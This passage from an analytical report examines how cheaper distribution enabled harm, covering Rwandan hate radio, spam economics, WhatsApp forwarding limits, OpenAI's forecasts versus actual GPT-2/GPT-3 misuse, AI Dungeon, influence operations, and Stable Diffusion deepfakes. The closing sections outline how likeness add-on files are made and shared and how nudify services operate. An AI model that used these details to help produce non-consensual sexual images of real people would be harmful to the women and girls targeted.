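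Straus also drew on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of the 176 who answered the question, about 85% said radio had not led them to take part in attacks. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. But he found that the broadcasts set off some attacks in and around the capital, Kigali, and strengthened the hardliners. He called these effects marginal but real.

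Some of Straus's evidence about reach is weaker than it looks. The low UN figure for individuals is compatible with a census that found radios in 34% of households, since a household had about five people. Straus also relied on a witness who said that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, but Yanagizawa-Drott's data from the Rwandan broadcasting agency give its power as 1,000 watts. The evidence on content is also thin, since only four of the 34 broadcasts that the tribunal transcribed definitely date from the worst month.

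The survey is harder to dismiss, but it is consistent with an estimate of 10%. If a few leaders listened to the radio and then went from house to house, most of the people they recruited would truthfully say that a neighbour or an official had persuaded them. Straus was arguing against the idea that radio drove most of the killing, and Yanagizawa-Drott's figures don't support that idea either. Straus reached essentially the same conclusion when he returned to the subject in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

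Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, questions the 10% itself, mainly because he thinks reception is a poor measure of listening. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable radios to work, including to the fields. Danning suspects that Rwandans did the same and may have gathered in the evenings wherever the signal was good. One Rwandan militia member used to listen on his roof and tell his neighbours what he had heard. If that was common, people in villages with bad reception still learned what was broadcast. But this error would usually make the measured effect too small, because villages' exposure to the broadcasts would have differed less than the reception map suggests. It would exaggerate the effect only if it was related to violence in some other way.

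Danning also removed radio reception from the statistical model and found that the model predicted violence about as well as before in villages that hadn't been used to fit it. This is a reason for caution, but a real cause may add little to a prediction if it explains only a small part of the variation. Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the data by commune and found no significant link between radio reception and the level of killing. The figure of 51,000 is therefore uncertain. The case that the broadcasts had some effect is much stronger, since even the sceptics accept that they led to particular attacks.

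### Email and the price of sending

Email began on the ARPANET, a network that the US Department of Defense funded so that researchers could share computers. In 1971 an engineer, Ray Tomlinson, sent the first email between two of its machines. The users were mostly researchers and their institutions. There was no charge per message, and the system did not reliably check who had sent it.

In November 1975 Jon Postel, one of the network's designers, warned in a short memo on junk mail that a computer on the network had no way to refuse messages from a particular sender that was misbehaving or just annoying. In 1978 a salesman at the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to about 400 users, many of whom complained. Junk mail remained a minor problem while the network was small and its managers could reprimand offenders. When the internet opened to businesses and the public in the 1990s, the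 number of people a stranger could write to rose from thousands to many millions, and sending a message still cost almost nothing.

That price is what makes spam possible. An advertising campaign pays as long as

chance of a sale per message × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares spam with advertising by post. Estimates of the cost of postal advertising start at about $250 per thousand letters, and an average campaign gets a response from 2.15% of recipients. At that rate, a million letters would cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 responses, or about $12 per response. Sending a million spam emails through a commercial spammer cost a little under $80.

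The chance of a sale was unknown, because spammers don't publish accounts. Kanich and colleagues measured it without sending any extra spam to the public. They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected home and office computers that criminals controlled remotely. Some of the infected machines sent the spam, and others relayed instructions from the criminals' servers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in some of the emails so that they led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no names or card numbers, and the researchers counted anyone who reached the purchase page as a sale.

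Over 26 days, the altered campaign sent almost 350 million emails and made 28 sales, or about one for every 12.5 million emails. Nearly all the sales were of "male-enhancement" products. The orders totaled $2,731.88, an average of just under $100.

Spammers usually receive a commission on each sale. If the commission is half the price, as Kanich and colleagues assume, they earn about $49 per sale, and dividing their costs by that amount gives the number of sales they need to break even.

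| Method | Cost of a million messages | Sales needed to break even at $49 each |
|---|---|---|
| Post, at the low estimate | $250,000 | About 5,100, or one in 200 letters |
| Spam through a commercial sender | $80 | 1.6, or one in 610,000 emails |
| Spam at the sales rate measured on Storm | Must be below about $3.90 | 0.08, or one in 12.5 million emails |

A postal advertiser with Storm's response rate would lose almost all the money it spent. More surprisingly, so would a customer paying a commercial spammer, who would have spent more than $25,000 to send the 350 million emails, about twenty times the sender's commission. Yet the spam kept coming, which suggests that somebody was making money from it.

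Kanich and colleagues think Storm's owners most likely ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The campaign used nearly the same distribution of addresses as the emails Storm sent to infect new computers, which must have come from its owners. Sending another million emails cost the owners practically nothing, because they used other people's machines and connections. Scaling up from their eight machines, which handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, the researchers estimated that the whole network took about $7,000 a day in pharmacy orders, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. The higher rate would come to around $3.5 million a year. They warn that these are guesses from 28 sales in one campaign, and that nobody should apply the conversion rate to other kinds of spam.

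Spam was hard to stop because sending it cost almost nothing. If filters blocked nine emails out of ten, a spammer could send ten times as many. According to Kanich and colleagues, spammers started using infected computers because of blacklists of known senders, and started varying every message because filters looked for repeated text. By 2008, estimates of the total exceeded 120 billion spam emails a day. Recipients and their email providers bore most of the burden, in time and equipment.

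A small charge per email would have made the Storm campaign lose money. At a hundredth of a cent per email, the campaign would have cost about $35,000 and earned less than $3,000 in sales, while someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay $1. But the charge would be difficult to collect from criminals who send from hijacked computers, because the computers' owners would get the bill. It would also fall on charities, clubs and software projects with large mailing lists, which, like spam, exist because sending email is free. Email providers left sending free and invested in filters, which worked well enough that most people kept using email.

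### WhatsApp and the forward button

WhatsApp started in 2009 as an app that let people show a short status, such as "at the gym", next to their name on friends' phones. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, soon turned it into a messaging service. By 2016 it encrypted all messages so that only the people in a conversation could read them. It was cheap or free, worked on basic smartphones and became the normal way to keep in touch in India, Brazil and many other countries.

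WhatsApp described its service as private, and most of the traffic fits that description. The company has said that about 90% of messages go from one person to another, and that most groups have fewer than ten members. But a group could have up to 256 members, and a user could forward a message to many groups at once with a few taps. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 58% of Brazilian users belonged to groups with people they didn't know. A message could therefore pass from strangers to family groups and back. Each recipient got it from someone in their own list of chats, often with no sign of where it had come from.

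In 2017 and 2018, false warnings about child kidnappers circulated in India in this way. One video that frightened many people came from a Pakistani child-safety film, cut so that a staged kidnapping looked real. Crowds attacked strangers they mistook for kidnappers, and news organisations counted at least two dozen deaths over the two years. On 1 July 2018, a mob killed five men in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra.

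It is hard to say how many of these people would have lived without WhatsApp. Rumours about kidnappers had led to mob killings in India before anyone had a smartphone, and a crowd still has to gather and decide to attack. No study of these killings could compare similar villages with and without the messages, as Rwanda's hills allowed researchers to do with radio. WhatsApp plausibly made the rumours spread faster and further, and added video that seemed to prove them.

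After the Indian government demanded action, WhatsApp announced in July 2018 that it would test limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. The limit elsewhere was 20. In January 2019 the company extended the five-chat limit worldwide. Users could still write what they liked and send the same videos, and the encryption didn't change. The limit is a rare case of a company deliberately changing how far messages could easily travel while leaving the rest of the service largely alone.

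A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a limit could do. Suppose everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many groups as the app allows, and each group has 100 members who haven't seen it yet.

| Forwarding limit | New forwarders if 1 reader in 1,000 passes it on | New forwarders if 1 reader in 100 passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| 256 chats | 25.6 | 256 |
| 20 chats | 2 | 20 |
| 5 chats | 0.5 | 5 |

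A message keeps spreading if each person who forwards it leads, on average, more than one other person to forward it, and dies out if that average is below one. In this example, a forwarding limit of five stops the dull message, but the alarming one still spreads quickly. Unfortunately, a rumour that someone is stealing children is likely to spread like the alarming one.

De Freitas Melo and colleagues built a more realistic model from public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They joined the groups through open invitation links and tracked images over two and a half months around an election in each country. The Indian data alone covered 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. They linked groups that had a member in common so that they could simulate a message passing from one to another.

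Their simulation is based on models of how disease spreads. A user who hasn't seen the message is "susceptible", one who has seen it is "exposed", and one who passes it on is "infected". Each exposed user has some chance of becoming infected and sending the message to other groups, up to the forwarding limit. The researchers ran the simulation with limits of 256, 20 and 5 groups, and varied how tempting the message was to share.

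Lower limits slowed the message down, tenfold according to the paper's results but up to a hundredfold according to its conclusions. They did not stop very viral content. When the researchers set the pace from the real gaps between posts in India, about 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five. The Indian groups showed more automated, spam-like posting than the others, which may partly explain the speed. In Indonesia the message took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users.

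A delay can still be useful. About 80% of the images disappeared from the groups within two days, so a message that spreads slowly may lose people's interest before it reaches most of them. The delay also gives fact-checkers and the police more time. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could use it to switch off forwarding for a suspicious message while many people have seen the message but few have passed it on. WhatsApp's encryption makes this difficult, since the company can't read messages to decide which are suspicious.

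The model covers only public political groups, which are larger than most groups and include more strangers. It also can't show how real users behaved when the limit changed. The main evidence on that comes from WhatsApp itself. The company said that the limit of five cut forwarded messages worldwide by about 25%. In April 2020 it added a stricter rule: a message that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards could go to only one chat at a time. Within weeks it reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%.

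The 25% fall is much smaller than the slowdown in the simulation, although the two are different measures. One likely reason is that most people never forwarded anything to more than five chats, so the limit didn't affect them. The 2020 rule targeted the messages that had already travelled furthest, and it had a bigger effect on those.

Only WhatsApp can count forwards on its network, so outsiders can't check its figures. The figures include jokes and flood warnings as well as false rumours, so part of the reduction in forwarding was a loss to users. They also don't show that the limits saved lives. WhatsApp had also begun to label forwarded messages and paid for newspaper advertisements about false rumours, while the police and local officials ran their own campaigns. Any of these could have contributed to a fall in attacks.

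### Cases chosen with hindsight

Radio, email and WhatsApp are in this section because their harmful uses are well known, so they are a poor guide to how often a change in distribution leads to serious harm. The price of pocket calculators, for example, fell from several hundred dollars to less than twenty during the 1970s, which gave almost everyone in rich countries access to fast arithmetic. Teachers worried, but no wave of misuse followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 technologies became much cheaper or easier to use and that ten of them then caused serious harm. The rate of serious harm would be 5%, but a writer who chose three examples from those ten would find it in every case.

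Knowing the outcome also makes it look more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal to people and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He first told some of them that one of these outcomes had happened. They rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, whichever outcome it was, and mostly didn't notice that the information had influenced them.

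Postel's memo on junk mail illustrates the difficulty. It seems prophetic now, but engineers write many memos about possible problems, and historians rarely collect the ones about problems that never appeared. The memo shows that somebody had thought of unwanted messages by 1975, but not that he or anyone else should have expected 120 billion a day, or that the designers would have been right to make email less open when it had a few thousand users. Of the kinds of miss described earlier, this one could be a risk that people ranked too low or one that they reasonably accepted, and the memo alone isn't enough to tell which.

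Hindsight is less likely to bias the measurements than the choice of cases. Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with each other, so his estimate for Rwanda doesn't depend on why anyone chose to study the country. The break-even calculation for spam holds for any message with a known cost and response rate. But neither shows how likely the next cheap medium is to attract a similar use. To learn that, researchers would have to list changes in distribution as they happen, write down what they expect, and later count the harmless changes as well as the harmful ones.

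Radio, email and WhatsApp carry messages that people have already made, while an AI model can also make the message. The three cases are therefore better evidence about the effects of spreading messages further than about the effects of giving more people access to a skill.

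## GPT-2 and GPT-3: fake news was feared, spam and role-play arrived

Before releasing its language model GPT-2 in full in 2019, OpenAI wrote down how it expected people to misuse it. It later described how people had misused the model's successor, GPT-3. We can therefore compare expected misuse with actual misuse, which we can't do for radio, email or WhatsApp. The company worried most about propaganda. Once outside developers could build on GPT-3, OpenAI also had to deal with advertisements for dubious medical products, racist role-play and, in one popular game, sexual stories about children.

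### What the forecasters expected

In February 2017, AI and security specialists met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI maliciously in the near future. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results, covering technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. OpenAI was one of the organisations behind the report.

Several of their scenarios relied on machine-written text. Criminals would collect personal details online and generate emails in the style of a victim's real contacts. Chatbots would win people's trust over long conversations. Propagandists would send personalised messages to voters in swing districts, or drown out reliable information with false or distracting posts.

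The argument behind these scenarios was mostly that AI would reduce the work an attack requires. In spear phishing, a fraudster tailors a message to one person, which means choosing a suitable victim, researching their friends and colleagues, and writing something plausible. If AI did part of this work, more people could carry out these attacks, and they could target victims who had not been worth the effort before. They might not need to speak the victim's language.

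Brundage and colleagues warned that people would also invent unforeseen malicious uses. But they considered only cases in which someone sets out to undermine the security of another person, an organisation or a group. Someone who writes racist fantasies with a chatbot for their own amusement isn't obviously doing that, so such use was largely outside their scope.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, and on familiar topics the result was reasonable about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It also mentioned "other applications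 we can't yet anticipate".

Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version about a twelfth the size. It knew that other researchers could build their own, but thought the delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity.

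### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, studying each before it published the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
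| August | 774 million | 52% | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | An updated report and a detector |

Some research during these months was worrying. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain picked the best fake news stories from several versions of the model and showed them to readers. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it learned to produce text consistent with each ideology.

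Capability tests suggested that GPT-2 could write usable propaganda, at least when a person chose the best results. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because students had already published a similar one and partly because the company had seen very little misuse.

To look for misuse, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The lowest tier had few skills and little money, and might just be curious. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier was skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, including those working for governments.

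OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but most of them seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. They found no direct misuse on public forums and only a few explicit plans for it.

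This is decent evidence about the two lower tiers in 2019, but it provides little evidence about the top one, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, since government operators are much harder to observe. The evidence also came from a time when the model was awkward to use. Adam King had already launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the released versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. But anyone who wanted a steady supply of convincing spam still had to write software and check the output by hand.

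Solaiman and colleagues saw that this difficulty might not last, because it gave somebody a reason to build a public API for producing text in bulk. They wrote that "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors", and compared the situation with deepfake apps and with LOIC, a program that lets people with no technical skill flood a website with traffic. They considered the threat substantial but said its timing was hard to predict. Seven months later, OpenAI itself launched a text-generation API.

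### What people did with the GPT-3 API

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering developers GPT-3 through the API. Customers sent in text and paid to get back the model's continuation. Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying this arrangement, which they called "central access", because it might let many people use a capability while making misuse easier to prevent. OpenAI started with a private trial, reviewed what customers wanted to build, and limited how much text they could generate.

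GPT-3 was distributed differently from GPT-2, but it also wrote much better, and some of the new misuse may have come from that. It was easier to use, but people needed OpenAI's approval to get access, whereas anyone could download GPT-2's weights.

In March 2022, Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2018 report, and seven colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes went far beyond disinformation and included spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of the misuse, and had anticipated the rest but not expected it to be so common.

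OpenAI had initially designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political text and, for its programming model Codex, malware. It was slower to act on some misuse that its rules didn't clearly cover. Public safety benchmarks didn't help much. Some used multiple-choice questions although customers were generating text, and some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

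Among the four kinds of miss described earlier, medical spam seems to belong with the uses that OpenAI imagined but ranked too low, since spam was on its 2019 list. Racist role-play is harder to classify. Solaiman and colleagues had discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that trolls provoked into posting offensive messages on Twitter. They knew that people would try to get a bot to say vile things, but Tay's messages were public, while role-play through an API may have no audience beyond the person typing.

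The retrospective is weaker evidence about how common each use was. It doesn't break misuse down by type, and it can include only actors OpenAI caught. Propaganda is harder to catch than a racist fantasy, which usually contains words a filter can look for. A propagandist's request for three friendly comments about a trade agreement looks like anyone else's request. OpenAI was also reviewing customers' plans with propaganda in mind, which may have kept propagandists away. If so, the forecast looks wrong partly because the company acted on it.

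Counting actors also doesn't measure the harm they do. Suppose 300 people each write a racist story that nobody else reads, while one influence operation gets a false story in front of 100,000 voters. Role-play would be 300 times as common, but the operation would reach far more people. In terms of the formula from the first section, OpenAI misjudged the share of people who would try each use, but it could still have been right that propaganda was the greater danger.

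### The limit on output length

Because of this forecast, OpenAI's early safeguards included a limit on the length of the text GPT-3 could generate. The limit was aimed at influence operations. People running earlier ones had written long misleading articles by hand, and a model that produced such articles on demand would have saved them a lot of work.

The limit also frustrated customers who had legitimate reasons to generate long text. OpenAI therefore let a small number of them do so in a pilot, and found that restricting length had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading content look popular or draw people into engaging with it.

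The limit did so little because long texts can be split across requests and short ones never reach it. If the maximum were 200 words per request, someone who wanted a 1,000-word article could make five requests and join the results, which would be a bit slower but still much quicker than writing it. A 30-word comment, an advertisement for a miracle cure or the next line of a role-play would fit in one request.

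However, the pilot included only a few customers OpenAI knew about, who were probably less likely than a random stranger to break the rules. The result is good evidence that the limit wasn't needed for customers like them, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had lifted it for everybody.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. The player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. The game attracted 100,000 players that December. OpenAI had already listed games among the good uses for GPT-2.

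Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) gives the fullest account of the game's problems with sexual content. Some players soon found that the game wrote sexual scenes well. Others got them without asking, in one case after trying to mount a dragon. Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that the game had made some players deeply uncomfortable, and said the company was working on a filter. In the early months, players posted warnings that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual situations.

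In July 2020 Latitude moved AI Dungeon to GPT-3, after OpenAI gave it early access. One experienced player said that the writing improved enormously and that the game became more creative with sexual themes. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for sexual content, hate speech and profanity, but it exempted Latitude.

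In April 2021, OpenAI learned from a new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to write about sexual encounters involving children. This was nine months after the game moved to GPT-3 and well over a year after players' first warnings. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* traces the game's content problems to the arrival of GPT-3, but Wired's account shows that they began with GPT-2. The stronger model made the stories better, but players had already started asking for them when the game gave them an easy and private way to do so. OpenAI didn't need a sophisticated test to discover the problem, because players had been discussing it in public for about seven months by the time OpenAI gave Latitude access to GPT-3.

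OpenAI, which developed the model, and Latitude, which developed the game, had different information. Latitude knew enough to have banned players for generating sexual content about children. OpenAI had the power to require filters, but acted only after its own monitoring found the problem. It is unclear why OpenAI had exempted Latitude, so we can't tell whether it overlooked the risk or accepted it for a game that needed some freedom. Either way, OpenAI had an obvious occasion to reassess the risk when Latitude replaced GPT-2 with GPT-3 in a game that already had this problem.

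Latitude's new filter was so crude that, according to players, a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. Players were also furious that staff might read private stories, many of which were sexual but involved only adults. One player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words suggesting that they were sexually explicit. This rough word search doesn't show how many stories involved children, but it suggests that a product sold as a fantasy adventure was also used heavily for sexual stories.

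In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude agreed on a compromise. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to its own, slower models and apply its own, narrower content rules. This kept the requests OpenAI objected to away from GPT-3 but let players continue writing whatever Latitude allowed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* dates the incident to 1 April 2021, around the time OpenAI found out.

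### Code completion and other useful surprises

OpenAI's predictions about good uses were incomplete too. In February 2019 it expected models like GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and improved speech recognition, but it didn't mention programming. By November, a former OpenAI intern had built Deep TabNine, which suggests how to finish a line of code in any programming language. It learned from about two million files on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI later built its own programming model, Codex, and offered it through the API.

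Other developers used GPT-2 to correct grammar, write poetry and, in a demonstration, answer medical questions. GPT-3's customers used it for copywriting and for summarising large collections of written feedback, which had previously been impractical. OpenAI reported big productivity gains on some of these tasks, and said that these gains sometimes led to people losing their jobs.

Surprises like these mean that caution has larger downsides than it seems to in advance. If OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 to the uses on its 2019 list, it would have blocked code completion along with the unexpected misuse. But some of its safeguards had unexpected benefits. The limits on how quickly customers could generate text, meant to stop spam, also helped honest customers control their bills.

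### Influence operations arrive late

In May 2024, more than five years after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations that used its models. By then anyone could use ChatGPT without programming. Michigan Public (2024) described an Israeli operation that used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent the people who supposedly posted them. All the operations in OpenAI's report mixed AI text with other material.

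Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, said that AI let the operators write more and translate better. But they still struggled to reach people in a way that seemed credible. The 2019 forecast had concentrated on the cost of writing propaganda, but according to Nimmo, writing had not been the main obstacle.

The operations may have started before they were reported. Government operators were the group that OpenAI couldn't see in 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues already knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. So although public reports confirmed the forecast late, we don't know when it actually came true.

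Both kinds of misuse have appeared since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including influence operations, a scam apparently run from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams and four influence operations. Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, we can't tell from these reports which kind is more common.

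In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts linking to the institute's website. The articles on the website didn't come from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

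A second Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in October, was more successful. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

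OpenAI grades such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three. The research centre was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The grade applies to the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

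An Iranian operation, exposed at the same time, comes closest to the fake news that OpenAI feared in 2019. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and their pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. One of the publications had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the campaigns that got stories into established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

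OpenAI found it striking that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That fits Nimmo's view, since the operators reached audiences through editors, employees and existing publications. But OpenAI can study only the accounts on its own service, and it noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people behind these operations may use different models at different stages of their work.

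## Stable Diffusion: open weights and sexual deepfakes

In August 2022, the developers of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, let anyone download it. They then couldn't cut off people who misused it, as OpenAI could with GPT-3 by closing their accounts. People have since built many useful things on the model, but also tools for making fake sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls.

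### What the model card listed

CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion using computing power from another company, Stability AI. Researchers could get the weights from 10 August, and everyone else could get them 12 days later, on 22 August. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 over nine months.

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists eight kinds of misuse, including impersonating people without their consent and sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". The second item concerns viewers' consent, so only broader items, such as impersonation and demeaning or harmful representations of people, cover a woman shown in a fake sexual image. CompVis took the list from the card for DALL-E Mini, a weaker image generator, and noted that it applied in the same way. The Stable Diffusion card doesn't estimate how likely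 any of the misuse was.

It does warn that the training data included adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safeguards. It also says that the model might not generate faces and people properly, which may have made convincing fakes of real people seem a distant problem.

Sexual deepfakes had been in the news since 2017, so this use was foreseeable. The developers either ranked the risk low or accepted it, and the model card isn't enough to tell which. They could not easily have assessed the tools and businesses that other people would build around the model.

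### What changes when people download a model

A company that hosts an image generator can check every request and picture, but a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, where nobody else sees what they make. Stable Diffusion's software came with a filter for sexual images, but users could turn it off.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between open and closed models. More people can get an open model, they can alter it more freely, and they can run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer can't take it back and can't easily monitor its use. The first three also account for most of the benefits of openness, so it is hard to remove the risks and keep the benefits.

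Monitoring seems to deter some of the worst offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), members of some dark web forums advise each other not to use hosted models, because the company running the model might trace them. These offenders still prefer open models, and some forums ban people who try hosted ones.

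### Add-on files and the sites that share them

Stable Diffusion could imitate famous people who appeared often in its training data, but not most other people. With small add-on files, it could imitate them too. Most of these files use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Microsoft researchers published for language models in 2021 and that hobbyists had adapted to Stable Diffusion by the end of 2022.

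A model's weights are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and adds a correction, which it stores as two much thinner tables, B and A:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 16,000, or 1.6% as many. The file therefore takes little computing power to make, is easy to share, and works with anyone's copy of the same base model. It can teach the model a style of drawing, a product or one person's face.

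To measure how many such likeness models people were sharing, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every model on Civitai, a popular sharing site, whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all of them showed celebrities, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

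They then looked at 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site. They left out rarely downloaded versions and classified the rest by their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women.

These figures count tools, and people can also use a likeness model to make ordinary portraits. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Nobody knows how many images people made with the downloaded models.

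The study gives better evidence of how skill spread. Training a likeness model could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes, according to online guides, but it needed more graphics memory than most home computers have. Most users didn't have to train one because they could download a model someone else had made. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models, an average of about 5,300 downloads for each uploading account, and one account had uploaded 975 of the models.

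Civitai's rules at the time applied mainly to the pictures on its pages. A creator could offer a model of a real woman as long as the sample images weren't sexual. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. That made the files harder to find but didn't affect copies people already had.

Stability AI had run into the same problem in November 2022, when it filtered most adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users disliked the new version and kept using the old one. More than two years later, Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

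### Nudify services

Using an add-on file still takes some skill and a suitable computer. A "nudify" service removes both requirements. The customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and the website returns a fake nude or sexual image.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that could make sexual deepfakes in March 2026. Their operators typically build on general image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Together the sites had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as $1 per picture. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could open, two checked visitors' ages.

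In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers. The market has probably grown, but the two figures don't show by how much. The newer study covered five times as many sites, including face-swap and clothes-changing tools that people may use for other purposes, and it probably counted a person who visited three sites three times.

These services also depend on many ordinary businesses:

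- Search engines supplied a quarter of the visits to the ten biggest sites, and social media supplied 3.6%. More than half of the visits were direct.
- Amazon and Cloudflare seemed to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.
- Some sites offer card payments that are really purchases of cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to notice what they are processing.
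- A network of about 45,000 apparently automated accounts on X promoted one service, according to Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*. The most active accounts got hardly any response.

Many services also pay people to bring in customers, and *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found some evidence that these rewards affect how much people promote a service. In October 2025, the app mentioned most in six Reddit communities gave itself the right to cancel users' rewards. Mentions of it then dwindled, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. This is only one app, and it is unclear whether fewer people used it, but its promotion fell without anyone having to change the underlying model.

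| Step | Who made the decision | What users no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Stable Diffusion's developers | The developer's permission |
| Add-on file | Whoever trained it | A base model that already knew the person's face |
| Sharing site | Civitai or Hugging Face | The ability to train a model |
| Nudify service | The site's operator | A powerful computer or any technical skill |

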